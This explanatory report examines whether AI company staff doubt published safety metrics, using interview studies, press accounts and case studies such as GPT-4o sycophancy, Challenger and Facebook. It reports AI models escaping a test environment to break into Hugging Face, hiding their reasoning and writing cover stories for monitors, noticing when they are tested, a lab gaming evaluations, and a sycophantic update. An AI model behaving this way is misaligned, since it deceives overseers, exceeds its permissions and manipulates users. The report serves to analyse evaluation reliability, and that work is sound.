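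The specialists in language processing had a clearer reason to use rankings they doubted. All three said that reviewers of academic papers expected comparisons with the highest-ranked models. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that some red-team researchers also used datasets they had doubts about. One participant took harmful instructions from AdvBench, the set of 520 prompts that Kaur audited, although he thought many of them differed only superficially. Another used BeaverTails and made the same complaint. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Some researchers reused a dataset for a fair comparison with earlier papers, and some because they had few alternatives.

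Practitioners' use of a metric is therefore poor evidence that they trust it, even when their managers point to that use. An evaluator may include a benchmark score in a system card because competitors report it, while privately thinking that it shows very little.

Practitioners who ignore a metric do not necessarily distrust it. Speaking about model rankings, a researcher in human-computer interaction told Sadeghi and colleagues, "I've never checked it." Another participant did not know what a score of 68% or 72% meant on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. Neither remark shows that the speaker thought the numbers were wrong. Similarly, an engineer who builds a customer-service chatbot may have no use for a score on biological weapons but still trust it. When the developers interviewed by Li and colleagues said that their companies' safety decisions did not draw on published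 benchmarks, some may have meant that the benchmarks were bad, and others that they did not fit the product.

A practitioner who considers a score irrelevant to a product is doubting the company's inference only if the company has told readers that the score supports a claim about that product.

### Red-teamers whose findings were unwelcome

Ren and colleagues give the most detailed accounts of organizations hindering safety testing. Eleven of their participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and delay. When people in the organization oppose or postpone the changes a finding requires, Ren and colleagues call it "organizational resistance."

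In one exercise, a contractor was attacking a system while a "blue team" defended it. On the fifth day, he recalled, his boss hinted that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team first made an AI weather-forecasting product issue false disaster warnings, which the team's leaders thought might be entertaining enough to promote the product on social media. The team then broke into the underlying system and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. According to the contractor, the flaw was in the system's architecture and the defenders couldn't fix it.

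Ren and colleagues give only the contractors' side of these stories, and a manager might have had a good reason to stop an attack on working sensors. Even so, a success rate calculated from either exercise would be misleading, because it would leave out whatever the attackers would have found if they had continued at full effort. Readers of a published red-team result usually cannot tell whether this has happened.

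A red team can also find little even when nobody orders it to stop. Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational inertia" for working conditions that discourage red-teamers from looking hard enough. One participant said people who know how the developers trained a model tend to attack it where the defenders expect. Another said a manager had told the team to invent new attacks and skip those already documented online, because the engineers would already have fixed them. If nobody tests that assumption, an old attack may still work on a system that has passed its red-team exercise.

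Their third term, "organizational mediocracy", describes organizations that deal only with the worst problems, often to satisfy a regulator. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot could pass this test and still give dangerous advice that used none of the listed terms. A red-teamer at an e-commerce company said the company would avoid being the worst in the industry on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least" compliant. She said this was because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single the company out.

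Red-teamers often lacked the standing to object. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another project's red team consisted of four part-time interns. One participant said his boss had implied they should not be too harsh on the blue team. A hint like that may be enough to soften a report, even if nobody asks to change the results.

Some organizations did respond to bad news. A red-teamer for an app that lets users try on makeup and clothes said that early results had fallen short of the standard for Apple's App Store. This put the team under a lot of pressure, but it also meant that the app had to meet an outside company's rules before release. In the American interviews, the research scientist who built safety tests told Hardy and colleagues that falling scores had led developers to discover mistakes. The results came late, but some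 of his colleagues worked into the night to get a better version of a model ready before release.

The accounts from China show that managers sometimes restrict tests or resent their results, but not how common this is or whether it happens at the companies that publish the most closely read system cards. None of the red-teamers quoted accused an organization of publishing a false figure. But the conduct they described would give an employee good reason for private doubt if the organization later cited the exercise as evidence of safety.

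### Doubts about the attack success rate

Researchers often summarize red teaming by the attack success rate. Many of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had trouble deciding what to count as a success. A model might refuse at the start of a reply and then give harmful information further down. An attack might work once and fail the next time. A model might answer a question about building a bomb with harmless, fictional instructions. One participant said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", so a high success rate can exaggerate the danger.

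Laws and local customs made some cases even harder. Two participants were unsure whether a model had violated copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. A researcher did not know how to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

Most of these studies produce too many replies for people to read. One participant had run a competition that generated more than two million conversations. Researchers therefore often use a language model to grade the replies, though eight of the 22 studies included some human checking. One participant who used a language model found that it sometimes gave the same prompt different scores. He thought that outright misclassifications were rare, but said of an inconsistent grader that "even if it is accurate, it cannot be trusted". To address this, he combined three automatic graders,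 although he knew that one of them, a simple search for harmful words, was easy to fool. Another participant wanted researchers to test any such grader on the specific task before relying on it.

The choice of attacks also limits the results. Nineteen participants had studied only single-message attacks. One of the three who had studied longer conversations said that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but provide them after several messages that conceal the purpose.

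These remarks are the closest thing in the five studies to private doubt about a published metric, because the speakers were discussing measures they used in their own published research. A reader could check whether a given doubt was private by seeing whether the researcher's paper mentions the weakness. But most of the speakers were students with an academic paper to defend. An evaluator at an AI company has more to lose by expressing the same doubt about a figure that supports a product's release.

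### What small samples can show

Five or eight interviews cannot establish how common an opinion is. If researchers picked five people at random from a profession and all five shared a doubt, the proportion of the profession that shares it could still be as low as 55%, because at that level the chance of all five sharing it is about 5% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With eight people who all agree, the figure is 69%. These are the best cases, and they assume random selection, which none of the studies used.

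The researchers recruited participants mostly through professional contacts, social media and introductions from earlier participants. Sadeghi recruited at the University of Waterloo, already knew some of the participants, and did all the interviewing and analysis alone. People who know each other often share opinions, so ten interviews within one network may reveal less than ten with people who don't know each other.

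Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited participants more systematically. They searched public collections for red-teaming datasets, listed 107 possible participants, ranked them by the visibility of their work and invited 76. Three of the 16 industry invitees accepted (19%), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32%). The difference could be due to chance, but the study still had very few participants from companies.

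It is hard to tell which way the selection distorts the results. People with a grievance may be more eager to talk, which would make doubt look more common than it is. Those who know the most about a company's unpublished tests may be the most likely to decline, perhaps because of confidentiality agreements, and their absence would hide some of the best-founded doubts. Hardy et al. and Li et al. both warn that participants may have wanted to appear competent. For AI researchers, that could mean sounding more skeptical of benchmarks than they are when choosing a model.

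Studies by different teams, working in different countries and asking different questions, repeatedly found practitioners who thought that standard tests did not reflect how people really use AI systems. Their small samples are enough to show that such doubts exist and what the reasons are, but not to estimate what percentage of evaluators distrust benchmarks, let alone what percentage do at a particular company.

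### Asking laboratory staff

Doubt about benchmarks in general is well documented, but hardly anyone has asked laboratory staff about the safety figures their own employers publish. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own staff, but employees may answer their employer more cautiously than they would an outsider. Journalists have reached more people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, but it is a news report rather than a survey, and the fears it describes concerned unreleased models.

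The closest thing to a survey across companies comes from AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees. With Coventry University, it designed an anonymous questionnaire for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover concerns employees might raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosing them. AIWI plans to publish a report on the findings.

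Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. AIWI tries to exclude impostors by controlling how it recruits people, asking about details that only insiders would know, and removing contradictory answers. It does not intend to compare companies, which may make employees more willing to take part but will prevent readers from connecting the answers to any one company's system card. The survey will be evidence of private doubt about metrics only if respondents say that a metric worried them.

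AIWI has also interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, many of them did not know, understand or trust their companies' internal reporting systems. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than dismissal. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, described a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. Both findings suggest that some concerns stay private, but neither shows that the concerns were about published figures.

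Companies may also oppose outsiders' attempts to question their staff. AIWI ran a campaign asking a company's employees whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels. According to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published by the news site Transformer, AIWI said an AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Because staff who distrust their employers' figures are hard to reach, the lack of survey results is only weak evidence that laboratory staff trust those figures.

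## Weighing resignations, leaks and open letters

Because surveys of laboratory staff are rare, most of what outsiders know about their views comes from people who resigned, talked to journalists or signed open letters. Nobody selected these people as a sample or asked them all the same questions. Their statements can still show that a doubt exists, and occasionally where to look for a fault, but readers first have to work out what each person doubted. Most were worried about how fast companies are developing AI, whether anyone can control it, or whether a model should be released, and very few mentioned a published figure.

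### Accounts from 2024 and 2025

In March 2024 Gladstone AI published a report on AI and national security that the US State Department had commissioned. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone shared some employees' concerns without naming the employees or their companies. One employee feared that their company couldn't contain a highly capable system that tried to escape. Many technical staff privately thought that their laboratories' security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing models. None of the four companies immediately responded to Perrigo's requests for comment.

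Those concerns were about company practice, but Gladstone also relayed one allegation about metrics. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one laboratory judged that it was gaming its evaluations by adjusting models to pass questions it knew in advance. If so, the scores would make the models look safer than they were. Gladstone did not name the laboratory, so readers cannot match the allegation to a published score.

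In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed the "right to warn" letter. They wanted AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so that employees could warn regulators and the public about risks. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the New York Times, which wrote that the group was exposing "a culture of recklessness and secrecy". The signatories complained about OpenAI's conduct and limits on their own freedom to speak, not about a safety metric.

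The Washington Post published a more detailed account in July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The employees had expected the model to pass. They objected to how OpenAI ran the tests, and the newspaper did not report that any of them thought a result was wrong.

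OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said that a week had been enough, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. He added that the team had rehearsed the tests beforehand and that OpenAI had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

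The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) reported that testers were worried about rushed releases. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) says that eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, described having "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. Automation could shorten testing without making it worse, so the number of days alone isn't a reason to distrust a score.

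Two other complaints in the story concern whether published metrics support conclusions about a model's safety. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done its most demanding tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, specialists train a model further on custom data to find out how dangerous it could become. In its safety report for the newer o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned such a result only for GPT-4o. A reassuring result for o3-mini might therefore reflect tests too weak to bring out its full capabilities. A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing saved checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

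### The letter on pacing AI development

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following week, staff of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories on July 28, which soon reached 1,171 and had passed 1,300 by September.

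The signatories are concerned about the pace of development, and their statement does not mention any company's safety figures. Signing it did not mean defying an employer, since Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Google's vice president for AI safety. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, OpenAI agreed that it might be necessary to pace development, and Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply.

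Some signatories added personal comments, a few of which relate more closely to evaluation. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had worked on capability evaluations for three years, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Neither said that a published result was wrong. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, cited two hacking benchmarks as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. She relied on test results to make her case, so her signature should not be counted as distrust of them.

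### An Anthropic researcher resigns

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Huo, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, NPR, 2026). Neither company responded to NPR's requests for comment, and the Associated Press also got no immediate response (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

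Coxon objected to the race between companies. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake, but thought it was inadequate to the pressure on it. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would lead companies to cut corners. Readers who cite his resignation as evidence that Anthropic's safety figures are false attribute to him a claim he did not make.

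One of Coxon's remarks to Mills does concern metrics. He said models "know when they're being tested" and called this a daily fact of working with them. That is a reason for caution about test scores, but Anthropic had already listed evaluation awareness as a limitation in its risk report. Coxon did not say the effect was larger than Anthropic had disclosed, or name a score it had distorted.

Two current employees publicly backed parts of his account. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, posted in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behavior.

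Hubinger's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's published finding that the risk from misalignment is low. Anthropic was assessing its own models at the time, while Hubinger was forecasting what AI in general might do over ten years.

Paraphrase can also make a statement stronger. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc quotes this accurately but then writes that the company "is not on a path to finding one", which turns Hubinger's uncertainty into a definite claim. Anyone recording testimony should copy the speaker's exact words and their date before interpreting them.

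### Doubts about unreleased models

The broadest press account of staff opinion is the Axios report of November 24, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). It cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The headline, "models too powerful to ever release", is therefore more definite than the opinions Mills gathered.

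These doubts are about control and whether to release the models. The employees may not disagree with their employers, since the sources also said that the companies were struggling to make the models safe enough for release. Some employees distrusted the leadership, fearing that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the quoted replies, neither spokesperson disputed that staff have these worries.

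Sources in the report said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If Anthropic or OpenAI later releases such a model and reports that monitors found little bad behavior in its written reasoning, an employee who had seen cover stories would have a reason to doubt that result. Neither company had published such a result as of November.

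One doubt that did concern published evaluations came from outside the companies. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said evaluations published before a release may not have been representative of how the model was later used. His reason was that companies had run models internally with safeguards switched off. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has acknowledged something similar about hacks by its own models. Chan doubts the inference from published evaluations to actual use, but he is an outside researcher who was speaking at a press briefing, so his doubt is neither private nor evidence of what staff think.

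### A procedure for weighing an account

An investigator first writes down the claim in the speaker's words and decides whether it concerns a number, an inference, a decision or no metric at all. The investigator can then consider whether the speaker has first-hand knowledge, how specific the claim is, whether its sources are independent, what motives the speaker might have, whether there are documents, and what the company concedes.

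Working at a company does not guarantee first-hand knowledge of its tests. One former OpenAI employee told the publication Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had done it. A former employee may also have left before the tests in question. The Washington Post's article on GPT-4o quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before launches. Saunders resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests that spring, so his remark is first-hand evidence only about earlier launches.

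Specific claims are easier to check, although they are not necessarily more likely to be true. "Neither company is acting responsibly" is a judgment that no record could settle. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports sources' claim that the company never delivered the computing power it had publicly pledged to research on controlling highly advanced AI. The pledge is not a safety metric, but the allegation can be checked because it compares a published figure with something the company could look up.

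Several reports can come from one set of sources. Articles in City AM and The Decoder, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), all relied on the Financial Times for the story about shorter testing. A reader who saw all four articles had heard from the same eight people, and some or all of those eight may have been repeating what one colleague told them.

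Several sources making the same claim are much stronger evidence if each learned of it independently. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company tested the wrong version of a model. Suppose a source is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. Three independent sources multiply the odds by 4³, or 64, which raises the probability to about 88%. If all three are repeating one colleague's account, the odds rise only fourfold and the probability to about 31%. Investigators rarely know the real factor, but they can ask each source how they found out.

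A source's motive affects how carefully to check a claim, but not whether the claim is true. According to the Associated Press, skeptics see companies' warnings about AI as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he might have gained from harming a rival, but he criticized OpenAI as well. Companies have motives too. Nolan noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. With anonymous sources, readers usually have to trust the reporter's judgment of their motives.

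Documents can settle some of these disputes. Test logs would show how many days OpenAI's evaluators had, and a record of changes to the model would show whether a checkpoint was nearly identical to the released version. An investigator should ask whether a journalist saw such records or only heard about them. If nobody outside the company has seen them, the investigator can still identify the exact record that would settle the question, so that a reviewer with access can request it.

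A concession by the company is often the best evidence available to an outsider, because the company has little reason to invent a fault in its own work. In the GPT-4o case, both sides agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the schedule was tight, but disagreed about whether that was acceptable. Silence is much weaker evidence, because a company that does not answer a reporter on the day of a resignation may not have prepared a statement.

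The table applies these checks to four of the accounts.

| Account | Who knew | Most checkable claim | What the company side said | Bearing on a published metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Three people familiar with the matter | Testers had one week | The week was enough, but "squeezed" | Indirect, since staff expected a pass |
| Testing of checkpoints, 2025 | A former technical employee | The tested version differed from the released one | The two were nearly identical | Direct |
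| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | A researcher who had worked at both companies | Colleagues believe AI could kill everyone | No reply to NPR, but two serving staff agreed | None |
| Axios report, 2026 | More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates | Some internal models hide their reasoning | Releases may slow, and hard safety work remains | None yet |

The account of the GPT-4o tests has the best support, but the complaint about checkpoints is more useful to someone checking a metric, because they can ask which checkpoint produced each score in a system card and what changed before release. The complaint comes from one person, and OpenAI may be right that the differences were trivial.

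### Who speaks and who stays silent

Staff who speak in public are unrepresentative, because those who are most worried have the most reason to resign or call a journalist, and reporters have little reason to write about an employee who trusts the safety figures. An open letter records only agreement. More than 1,300 people signed the July statement, but the signatures don't show how many of their colleagues read it and declined.

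Other pressures discourage staff from speaking out. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo that many of the employees who confided in his team expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they went public. The Washington Post's three sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Unvested shares give staff a financial reason to wait. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety employees in October 2026, which may have made others more cautious. So few people may know the details of an unpublished test that their employer could identify whoever leaked them.

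The number of people who publicly question a metric is a poor measure of how many doubt it. Suppose five people at a company of 1,000 do so. The company has ten doubters if half of them speak up, but 500 if only one in 100 does. Each doubter who resigns also makes the remaining staff look more confident on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Harris said that the people following the risks most closely were often the most worried, and Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If they are right, public testimony could understate concern among the best-informed staff, who may have the most to lose by speaking. But Harris was describing people who had chosen to confide in his team, and Marks was giving his own impression of his colleagues.

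A survey can help show whether a speaker's views are unusual. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's figure is higher and covers only the next decade, which makes the gap larger, but it is not wildly different. The comparison is about fear of AI in general rather than doubts about a company's own metrics.

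Who chooses to speak matters much less when a claim can be checked directly. A former employee who says that a company changed a model after testing it may be angrier than colleagues who stayed silent, but anyone with access to the record of changes can check the claim.

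## Learning from doubts that came before a failure

Outsiders rarely see the records that would settle a doubt, but after a serious failure an inquiry, a leak or the organization itself sometimes makes them public. Readers can then compare what insiders doubted beforehand with what went wrong. The four cases are a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, Facebook's figures on hate speech, which leaked documents called into question in 2021, and the driverless taxi company Cruise, which lost its California permits in 2023. The doubts matched the failure closely in some cases and poorly in others.

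### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, is the main record of what happened inside the company.

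OpenAI had two sets of reassuring results. Its offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, "generally looked good". It had also run A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had not published these results, so they were not safety metrics in the strict sense, but they served the same purpose inside the company, as evidence that the update was fit to release.

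The doubts came from experienced model designers who talk to each new model before launch, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI does not say how many of the designers had doubts or whether they put them in writing.

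Whoever approved the launch knew about these reservations. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

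The A/B tests failed for a reason that a tester could have worked out in advance. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also measured thumbs ratings, among other things, so they partly tested for the same approval that OpenAI had trained the model to win. Flattery would tend to raise the score on such a test. The results were probably accurate, since users did seem to like the model, but they did not show that the model was good for them.

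OpenAI's account is a concession, so it is good evidence of the faults it admits. It is weaker evidence that the testers had detected sycophancy, because OpenAI already knew the model was sycophantic when it wrote that they "were hinting at something important". A model can feel slightly off for many reasons, and most would not justify stopping a release.

Outside commentators focused more on the harm and the company's candor than on the testers. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin". He thought the update had worsened an existing pattern of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions, but the evidence was anecdotal and he wanted to know how often it happened. After a press report about chatbot conversations that had sent users "spiraling", Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared the company's public statements with what it had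 done.

### Challenger and the 1-in-100,000 estimate

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Management's figure was about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures nearer 1 in 100. If management had been right, NASA could have expected to lose only one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

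The best reason to doubt management's figure came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had studied all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Because each shuttle had two boosters, the risk per launch was double the risk per rocket.

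NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. In a February 1985 safety analysis, NASA argued that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

The shuttle's record of safe flights could not settle the dispute. Shuttles had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last, all without losing a crew. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% at the engineers' risk figure of 1 in 100 and nearly 100% at management's figure of 1 in 100,000. The record therefore favored management's figure by a factor of only about 1.3. The loss on the 25th flight was far more informative. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' figure and 0.025% at management's, so the loss favored the engineers' figure by a factor of almost 900.

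Near misses on earlier flights had revealed the problem before a loss. Gas had eroded the O-rings on some of them, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut one radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed and there is no safety factor. NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the points lay at twice the predicted value.

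The flight readiness reviews, at which officials approved each launch, included both evidence of O-ring erosion and arguments for accepting it. But the commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the recent O-ring problems, or that the boosters' manufacturer had at first recommended against launching. Managers below them knew and could have warned them. Over successive flights, people who knew about the damage had come to treat it as acceptable, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

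The engineers' probabilities are harder to date because Feynman drew partly on interviews that he and others held after the accident. The engineers also disagreed. Those at NASA's Marshall center estimated the risk of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated it at 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman made his own rough calculation from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds with perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. If at least one more surprise was likely in the next 250,000 seconds, and a mission used each engine for 500 seconds, the risk from surprises alone was 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

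All three engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so the accident did not test any of these engine estimates. The overall estimate of 1 in 100 was fairly close to the shuttle program's final record of two vehicles lost in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Officials may have wanted to protect NASA's funding by assuring the government of the agency's perfection, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they and their engineers had hardly communicated. Telling managers about the engineers' doubts might be enough if they believe the figure, but it will achieve little if they already share those doubts and are concealing them.

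### How 97% and 4% can both be true

Facebook regularly published its proactive detection rate for hate speech, the percentage of removed hate speech that its own systems had found before any user reported it. Rosen (2021), the company's head of integrity, gave the rate as over 97% in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, up from 23.6% when Facebook began reporting it. A casual reader might conclude that Facebook's software caught nearly all the hate speech on the site.

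Facebook employees who had studied its automated systems thought they caught very little hate speech. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries part of a Wall Street Journal investigation, quotes a senior engineer's note from mid-2019. He estimated that the systems removed posts accounting for just 2% of the views of rule-breaking hate speech, and thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term. In March 2021, another team estimated the share at 3% to 5%.

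Frances Haugen, a data scientist who left Facebook in May 2021, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes an internal study in which staff wrote that Facebook acted against approximately 2% of the hate speech on the platform. The study's next sentence, about the difficulty of reaching 10–20%, matches the engineer's note almost word for word, so the two are probably the same document and not independent estimates. CBS News' *Whistleblower*, the accompanying television interview, quotes a 2021 estimate of 3–5%, which appears to be the March team's. The Journal describes these percentages as shares of views, while the wording in the complaint suggests shares of posts. The two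 can differ considerably if a few posts draw most of the views.

Counting posts makes it easier to see why the published and internal figures are compatible. Imagine that users post 100,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 4,000 of them. If software found 3,880 of those 4,000 and users reported the other 120, then:

- the proactive rate is 3,880 ÷ 4,000 = 97%
- the share of all hateful posts that Facebook removed is 4,000 ÷ 100,000 = 4%

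Facebook's proactive rate excludes the 96,000 posts that stayed up, so Facebook could have missed ten times as many without lowering the rate.

The rate can rise while enforcement gets worse. Suppose software finds the same 3,880 posts, but staff who handle users' complaints remove another 1,000. The proactive rate is then about 80%. If the company cuts complaint handling until it produces only 120 removals, the rate rises to 97%, although total removals fall from 4,880 to 4,000. According to the Journal's documents, Facebook did something similar in 2019. It reduced the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that lowered the number of complaints, which made its software look more successful in the published statistics.

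Rosen denied that Facebook had misrepresented its progress. He acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and said the company considered prevalence the most important measure. Prevalence is the share of content views that are views of hate speech. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) explained a year before the leak that Facebook estimates it by sampling content that people have seen and having reviewers label it. The estimate was about 0.10% for the third quarter of 2020, and Rosen reported 0.05% a year later. He also pointed out that counting only removals ignores posts that Facebook can show to fewer people when its software suspects hate speech but isn't confident enough to delete them.

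That is a fair objection to using 4% as a measure of everything Facebook does. But the 97% is still not evidence that the software catches most hate speech, and neither is low prevalence. Hate speech could be a tiny share of views mainly because most people post about other things. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a billion views include 500,000 views of hate speech.

The employees recorded their estimates in internal notes, and the executives who chose what to publish could have included a removal share beside the proactive rate. The failure in this case was readers' loss of trust in the published rate once they saw the internal estimates, rather than an accident comparable to Challenger's. Haugen told CBS that Facebook "picks metrics that are in its own benefit". Her complaints alleged that the company had misled investors, and the SEC would not tell CBS whether it was investigating.

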